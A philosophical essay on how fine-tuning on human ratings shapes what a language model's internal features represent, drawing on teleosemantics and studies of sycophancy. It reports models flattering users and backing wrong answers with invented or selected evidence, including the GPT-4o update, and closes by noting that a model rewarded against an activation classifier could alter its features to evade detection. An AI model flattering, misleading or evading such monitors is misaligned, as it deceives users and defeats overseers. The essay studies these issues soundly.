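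Fine-tuning on feedback made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. The researchers did not intend this effect. In some answers, the models supported a wrong conclusion with invented or carefully selected evidence.

The extra approval in this experiment can't have come from greater accuracy, because the models' accuracy hadn't improved. To the extent that training strengthened components for making wrong answers convincing, their success condition was convincing the raters. Truth may still have influenced the rewards, since people continued to accept many correct answers. The experiment also used models far weaker than today's, and its time limits made careful checking difficult.

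*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on replies to users who had stated a common misconception. The reward model scored a reply that agreed with the user higher than one that merely contradicted the user 95 per cent of the time. A reply that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher about 45 per cent of the time.

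A rater may know that the user is wrong and still prefer a pleasant reply to a blunt one, so this preference for agreement is different from a shared mistake. "Human beliefs" is then too narrow a description of what the reward depends on, because taste also affects it. The large effect of adding an explanation suggests that the reward model responded to both a reply's accuracy and its manner, and that a bare correction often lost because it was unhelpful.

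More recent evidence suggests that people still prefer answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared eleven leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants rated flattering replies higher in quality, although those replies made them less willing to repair the relationship. Advice about a quarrel can't be checked against a correct answer, so the study doesn't measure how often people prefer false answers to true ones, and its participants were not professional raters. But it does show that people can rate an answer highly for a reason that has little to do with whether it serves them well.

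Together, these studies make it unlikely that fine-tuning gives every feature it strengthens the same kind of success condition. Fine-tuning may strengthen a component that helps calculate sunset times because it makes answers more accurate, and one that detects a user's opinion and favours agreement because it makes answers more flattering. The second component might still need accurate information about what the user believes, which would give the feature it reads discourse content.

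### Features that fine-tuning keeps

In the cases discussed so far, fine-tuning strengthened or weakened components, but much of a fine-tuned model was there before fine-tuning. Suppose that the latitude feature formed during prediction training because it helped to predict text about climate, flight times and the length of days, and that fine-tuning left it unchanged. It is unclear whether fine-tuning has given the feature a new function without changing it.

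If functions depend only on what made an item arise, the latitude feature's function is still to help predict text, because that is why it arose. But this view gives odd results in biology. Feathers probably first helped dinosaurs to keep warm or attract mates, and only later helped their descendants to fly. The view would then imply that a pigeon's wing feathers aren't for flying, which they surely are.

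In 1994, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a "modern history" theory of functions, on which an item's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it in the recent past. For example, natural selection has recently maintained wing feathers because birds with damaged or missing ones fly badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière need a similar theory for their argument, since they describe functions in terms of what explains why a trait persists. If the latitude feature persisted through fine-tuning because it helped to produce answers that raters approved, it has acquired a new function without changing.

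However, a feature can persist without being maintained by selection. A feature for the spelling of medieval Icelandic may survive in a chatbot whose raters saw only questions about phone bills. It had no effect on the rated answers, so the training program had no basis for changing it. For a retained feature to gain a function, it should have contributed to answers that scored well, and the program should have been disposed to weaken its effects if they had lowered the score.

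The training formula also penalizes the chatbot for moving its probabilities away from those of the original model, whatever the raters prefer. A feature might therefore survive because losing it would change those probabilities. That explanation depends on the earlier prediction training and gives the feature no new success condition.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by fine-tuning two copies of the same model. The first copy would learn from the raters' real choices. The second would learn from the same choices, but shuffled on questions that use the latitude feature, so that accurate answers won no more often than inaccurate ones. If the feature and its readers kept the same strength in both copies, the raters' choices would not explain why they survived. If they weakened only in the second copy, the real choices would have helped to maintain them in the first.

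The shared mistake about Rome shows why a feature and the components that read it may have different histories. The program could make the chatbot answer "New York" by distorting the latitude feature, but this would also spoil its answers about sunsets, which raters check. It could instead leave the feature alone and change a later component that compares the two cities. The feature would then still match the real latitudes, and rewards on most questions would depend on that match. The raters' mistake would have shaped only the later component.

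A feature with both histories could also keep its old function alongside the new one. Some of its readers might have their weights because they predicted text, and others because they produced approved answers. If the feature's content is the condition that helps explain all their successes, the older readers still count, and a feature that once helped to predict widely held errors may not become purely about the world. The modern history theory gives more weight to the recent readers, but it doesn't specify how far back "recent" extends. This matters little for feathers, which have been useful for flight for millions of years, but more for a chatbot that spent months learning to predict text and a much shorter time learning from raters.

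*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* avoids the choice between origin and maintenance because its deployment functions don't depend on training history. If a company deploys the chatbot to answer factual questions, a component that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning, and the answer "New York" is a failure even though every stage of the feedback process rewarded it. This standard fits what users want from such a chatbot, but it doesn't explain why the feature exists.

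## Whether human users are consumers

People use chatbots' answers to plan journeys, write letters and decide what to cook, so users might seem to be the consumers of whatever a chatbot represents. But in Millikan's theory, benefiting from a representation isn't enough to make someone its consumer. Her content rule, restated for a person, gives three tests:

1. Reading: does what the person does depend on the representation?
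2. Adaptation: has selection or learning fitted the person and the producer to each other?
3. Persistence: does the success of earlier users help explain why the producer still makes representations of this kind?

A person has to pass all three before the condition for her success can help determine what the representation is about.

### A scientist and a dog handler

Suppose a scientist wants to know which fields contain traces of a pesticide. She films bees' waggle dances, works out where the bees are feeding, and takes soil samples there. Where she samples depends on the dances, so she passes the reading test. She fails the adaptation test because she learned to read the dances, but the bees did not change to suit her. She also fails the persistence test because bees danced long before anyone studied them and would keep dancing if she stopped.

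If she were the dance's consumer, its content would be different. A dance that pointed to a freshly mown meadow would then be true, because she can take useful samples there. It is in fact false, because the consumers are the bees, and they need nectar.

Now suppose a handler teaches a dog to find explosives. She hides a packet in one of several suitcases and throws the dog a ball whenever it sits beside the right one. The dog learns to sit when it smells the packet, and she learns to tell a deliberate sit from a tired one. At the airport, she opens whichever suitcase the dog sits beside. Her search depends on this alert, and she and the dog have learned to work together. The dog still gives alerts because earlier ones led her to explosives and earned it a ball. She passes all three tests, so the alert can mean that there are explosives in the suitcase.

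A consumer can therefore belong to a different species from the producer. Even the scientist could become a consumer if she bred bees for many generations, using only colonies whose dances had led her to good sampling sites.

A detection dog's handler reads only the dog's posture. The brain state that registers the smell makes the dog sit, and the consumer of that state is the mechanism that controls sitting. Similarly, a chatbot's user reads its words, while parts of the model read its features. An ordinary user therefore fails the reading test for being a consumer of features, whatever the model's history. She may still be a consumer of the model's outputs, and her success in using them may indirectly affect its features.

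### Four histories of use

Whether users are consumers of a model's outputs depends on how the model came to produce them:

| Model | Do users read its outputs? | Are the model and its users adapted to each other? | Does users' success explain why it produces such outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model that nobody used during training | No | No | No |
| The same model, sold unchanged | Yes | Only the users adapt | Only why the company makes more copies |
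| A model retrained on users' ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as ratings reflect success |
| A product line in which use decides the successors | Yes | Yes, over several versions | Yes, for differences between versions |

Prediction training doesn't require anyone to read what the model writes. People wrote and kept the books and articles in the corpus partly because they were useful to readers. But those readers, like the rest of the world, affect the trained weights only through the corpus.

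If a company then sells the model unchanged, its customers read the outputs and learn which prompts work well. Their success also helps explain why the model is copied, because the company copies it to more computers when customers keep paying. Copying can establish functions in Millikan's theory, so a feature that helped produce useful answers might acquire a new function.

However, the company copies both useful and useless features. Similarly, a publisher may reprint a popular cookbook with a misprint in one of its recipes. The misprint remains because the book is useful, but the misprint isn't there to help cooks. The case for a function is stronger for a feature that contributes to good answers. Even so, the customers fail the adaptation test, because their use of the model hasn't changed how it produces its outputs.

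This result partly avoids an objection that Søgaard (2025) raises in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* to theories that let training history determine meaning. He imagines a model that already works so well that fine-tuning it into a chatbot changes nothing. People share copies of the original and the chatbot online, and all the copies are identical. If only the chatbot's history gives it understanding, some of these copies understand language and others don't, which he considers absurd.

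By the three tests, selling an unchanged model doesn't create such a difference, so a copy on a busy server has the same content as one in an archive. A historical theory still allows identical models to differ in content in other cases. Its defender can compare them to a banknote and a perfect forgery, which differ only in where they came from. The comparison helps less if content is meant to explain what a model does, since identical models do the same things.

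### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Users can also change a model through their ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened in an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI combines several reward signals in fine-tuning, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

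An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose a user asks whether to spend her savings on opening a café. The model can give a frank reply or a flattering one, and the company adds the main score to the users' score multiplied by a weight:

| Reply | Main score | Users' score | Total if the weight is 0.2 | Total if the weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
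| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.40 |

Training favours the frank reply if the weight is below 0.6 and the flattering one if it is above. The main score hasn't changed, but it no longer determines which reply training favours.

These users passed the reading test. Any who had learned how to get useful answers also passed the adaptation test, since their ratings changed the model in turn. The persistence test is harder to apply because a rating records approval, which can differ from success. The would-be café owner may click thumbs-up within seconds, but it could take her a year to find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, likewise attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

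Components that made GPT-4o more flattering may therefore have succeeded when the user was pleased. If so, they would represent what the user believed or wanted to hear, but not whether her café would make money.

Millikan also expects producers and consumers to cooperate. Jacob says their interests overlap, and reports the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber's argument that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides. A hearer who trusts a speaker gains if the speaker is truthful and loses if she isn't, so people need ways to judge whom to trust. If a reply flatters a user about her prospects and she acts on its bad advice, she benefits from it as a compliment but not as a description of her prospects.

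OpenAI's account is good evidence that users' judgments can enter a model's training. It is weaker evidence about how much of the flattery those judgments caused, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data, and OpenAI didn't report testing each change's effect on flattery separately.

### When users choose the next version

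Users also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like this version, and OpenAI released it because of their response, although its behaviour felt slightly off to some expert testers.

If a company repeatedly keeps the version that people prefer and builds the next one from it, the process resembles natural selection more closely than a single training run does. Versions vary, users' success with them affects which ones the company keeps, and later versions inherit the weights of those it kept. Søgaard notes that this makes a language model's proper function ambiguous, because models are trained on one objective but people also select them for their capabilities.

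But choosing between whole versions is a crude way to select features. Choosing one version out of eight provides at most three bits of information (log₂ 8), so five such choices provide at most 15 bits, which is very few for sorting millions of features. Natural selection also acts on whole organisms, but over many generations, and sexual reproduction separates useful traits from useless ones. Users' choices are more likely to explain a broad difference between two versions, such as how readily they flatter, than any particular feature.

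Inheritance may also be less direct than in this example. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each involving new fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes the same base model afresh each time, it copies the training procedure rather than the features that the previous fine-tuning created, so the new features can derive their functions only from that procedure.

### Words that serve speakers and hearers

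A person who reads the output of an untouched base model is still reading English, and English words have a much longer history than the model. Millikan treats words and grammatical forms as tools that people copy from one another. People keep saying "It's raining" because speakers usually want hearers to believe it, and hearers usually gain from a true belief about the weather. The sentence's stabilizing function, the effect that keeps speakers and hearers using it, is therefore to give hearers true beliefs about rain.

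The sounds of "It's raining" are largely a historical accident, since "Il pleut" works equally well in France. A speaker can also use the sentence for a purpose of their own, such as keeping a friend indoors on a sunny day. That speaker wants to create a false belief, but the sentence keeps the function it acquired from honest uses.

Hearers pass all three tests for being consumers of words. They act on what they hear, they have learned the same language as the speakers, and people still use its words partly because earlier hearers acted on them successfully. A user could therefore be a consumer of a sentence in a model's output without being a consumer of the model's features. But this requires the output to be a real English sentence, not just something that looks like one.

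The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a language model's outputs are meaningful even if no mental state accompanies them. A model produces words because of how people have used them, and people used them that way because it worked. On Grindrod's reading of Millikan, the outputs therefore belong to the same lineage as human uses of the words. If an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", the marks mean nothing, because the words' past usefulness doesn't explain why the ant made them.

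Grindrod adds a condition to exclude a program that picks each word by looking only at the one before. He thinks such a program can't capture why people use a word, whereas training makes a large model sensitive to the factors that lead people to use one. The distinction is less clear than he suggests. Even the simple program produces "umbrella" after "her" because people wrote those words together, and they did so partly because the words were useful. The condition is also hard to reconcile with his view of the model's inner states. If a model has learned when people use "rain", it presumably has states that distinguish passages describing rain from others, and those states provide a basis for discourse content.

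His main argument against models having inner states with content about the world is that a model could learn to predict a complex artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing. This is a good argument that accurate prediction doesn't require reference. But it doesn't settle what a model trained on English depends on, especially where the next token varies with the facts, as in a log of rainfall and river levels.

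Grindrod also uses "consumer" in a different sense, taken from the philosopher Gareth Evans. In Evans's account of names, producers have direct contact with the person or thing named, while consumers depend on what producers pass on. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use. This sense of "consumer" describes how a model depends on other speakers, not which mechanism uses its features.

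### Copied meanings and new names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) also argues that a model's outputs can inherit meaning from human writing. Its first example is a page about Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because its causal history leads back to a person who used the name.

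A language model's sentences are often new, so copied words alone don't make them meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The program copies the name and preserves the structure of the original sentence. A program that picks words at random could produce meaningful words, but any sentence they happened to form would mean nothing as a whole.

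One proposal is that large models preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand their output by following the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text usually produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Preserving intelligibility doesn't require the model to be truthful, and it doesn't show that any particular feature has content about the world.

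Inheritance of this kind can't explain new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person, and state some facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed after the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although by the rules of the task nobody in the training data had called him that. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which nobody could have written about before.

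Perhaps the reader's understanding gives the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald regard this as the most promising explanation for someone who denies that models have intentions, but they raise a problem. A frog could evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". A listener could use the croak to predict the weather, but it wouldn't be an English word.

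The three tests explain why. The listener is like the scientist who reads bee dances, because the croak didn't evolve for her use and her success doesn't explain why frogs make it. The tests would also exclude a sentence the wind happened to form in sand. But they don't immediately include "Marion Starlight", since nobody had succeeded in using that name either.

Derived functions may solve this problem. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the function of hiding it from predators. Jacob explains that on a particular occasion this gives the mechanism the derived function of matching the chameleon's skin to its background. The background may be one no chameleon has encountered before. People likewise copy the practice of introducing a name and then using it again, because this helps them talk about the same thing. "Marion Starlight" could derive its function from that practice if the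 model's use of the name belongs to the same lineage.

Lederman and Mahowald offer a different solution based on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the model itself might intend the name to refer to Robespierre. But interpretationism doesn't require an intention to correspond to any particular internal state, so this solution wouldn't determine what the model's features represent.

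Words whose reference depends on the occasion raise a further difficulty. Someone on the phone in Paris can say "It's raining" and mean that it is raining in Chicago. Jacob argues that a hearer can't work this out without considering what the speaker has in mind. If a model has nothing in mind, the sentence's lineage may give it a general meaning without determining which city it is about. Grindrod acknowledges that context-sensitive expressions need more work.

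### What designers' intentions can supply

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that a model's outputs can be true or false because its designers intended it to answer questions with true sentences. He regards this as a proper function in Millikan's sense. He compares the model to a thermostat, which has no intentions but whose display can be true because its designers made it to show the temperature.

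In Millikan's theory, a thing can derive a function from someone's intentions. Screwdrivers exist because they turn screws, but a user who intends to drive a particular screw into a plank can give a screwdriver that further function. A chatbot's answer could derive the function of stating the truth from the intentions of the chatbot's designers, even if no user's success had shaped the model.

Wheeler uses this account to reject the philosopher Steffen Koch's view that the names a model uses refer through the same chains of communication as the names people use. Wheeler argues that training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words. As evidence, he relies partly on ChatGPT's own explanations of how it works, which he knows are not based on introspection. His positive argument doesn't depend on how training uses the posts, since designers could give the outputs a function either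 way.

Lederman and Mahowald object that developers build models for different purposes. If one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot, it seems odd that only the chatbot's text should be meaningful. Wheeler could reply that the teams' purposes affect whether an output counts as a statement, while the words get their meanings from English. But then the outputs' meaning doesn't come only from the designers' intentions.

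Design is even less likely to give features their content. Unlike the part of a thermostat that responds to temperature, a language model's features aren't chosen by its designers. The designers' wish for true answers might give every useful feature the general function of helping to produce such answers, but it wouldn't make one feature represent rain and another latitude.

### From words back to features

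A feature that leads a model to write a sentence about rain isn't necessarily about rain itself, because a cause of a meaningful sentence doesn't always share its content. In an old printing press, for example, a roller presses the paper against the type. The roller works the same way for a weather forecast as for a wedding announcement, so it isn't about the weather when it helps print the forecast.

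An old thermostat might contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms and moves a pointer along a scale. The strip is a better candidate than the roller for sharing the content of what it helps produce, because the reading is useful only if the bend corresponds to the temperature. Designers also used such strips because people could rely on the readings. An output's content can pass back to its cause when the output's success both depends on how the cause varies and helps explain why the cause is there.

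A feature for rain resembles the strip in that it varies with what a passage describes and affects which words the model produces. But in a base model, whether a reader later uses those words successfully has no effect on the feature. The history of English may make the output about rain, but that isn't enough to make the feature about real rain. The feature's content still depends on what helped its consumers predict text.

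Retraining on ratings creates the missing connection. The training program calculates how a slight change in the feature's strength would change the average reward:

change in average reward = Σ (reward for answer × change in probability of answer)

In the café example, suppose that slightly strengthening a feature raises the probability of the flattering reply by 0.01 and lowers that of the frank reply by 0.01. If the weight on the users' ratings is 0.2, the average reward changes by 0.01 × 0.68 − 0.01 × 0.88, or −0.002, so the program weakens the feature. If the weight is 1, the change is 0.01 × 1.40 − 0.01 × 1.20, or +0.002, and the program strengthens it. The users' ratings therefore affect the feature through its effect on the replies, although the users never read the feature itself.

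The content that passes from users back to a feature is the condition that explains the reward, which may differ from the meaning of the sentence. For example, "Your café will be a great success" is about the café, but if the model learned to write such sentences because they please people, the feature behind them may be about the user's hopes. If users rewarded forecasts only after checking how the cafés did, rewards given this way could help give a feature content about the cafés.

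### A classifier that reads features directly

Some people do read features, with the help of a classifier. Suppose an operator trains a small network to turn on a warning light when it detects a pattern in a chatbot's activations that usually accompanies false answers. The operator passes the reading test because the feature controls the light, and she blocks an answer when the light comes on.

She usually fails the persistence test. Engineers typically train such a classifier after the model, without changing the model's weights, so the feature existed before anyone read it. Only the classifier has adapted, much as the scientist learned to read dances that bees were already performing. The light may have the function of warning about false answers because the operator built it for that, but the feature that triggers it could still be about what the user wants to hear, if flattering answers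 are often false.

The operator could become a consumer of the feature if she selected for it. For example, she might repeatedly train several versions of the model, keep only those in which the classifier correctly identified false answers, and train the next versions from their weights. Her success in blocking false answers would then help explain why the feature was still there. Rewarding the model whenever the light stayed off would be riskier, because the model could earn the reward while still giving false answers, by changing the feature so that the classifier no longer detected it.
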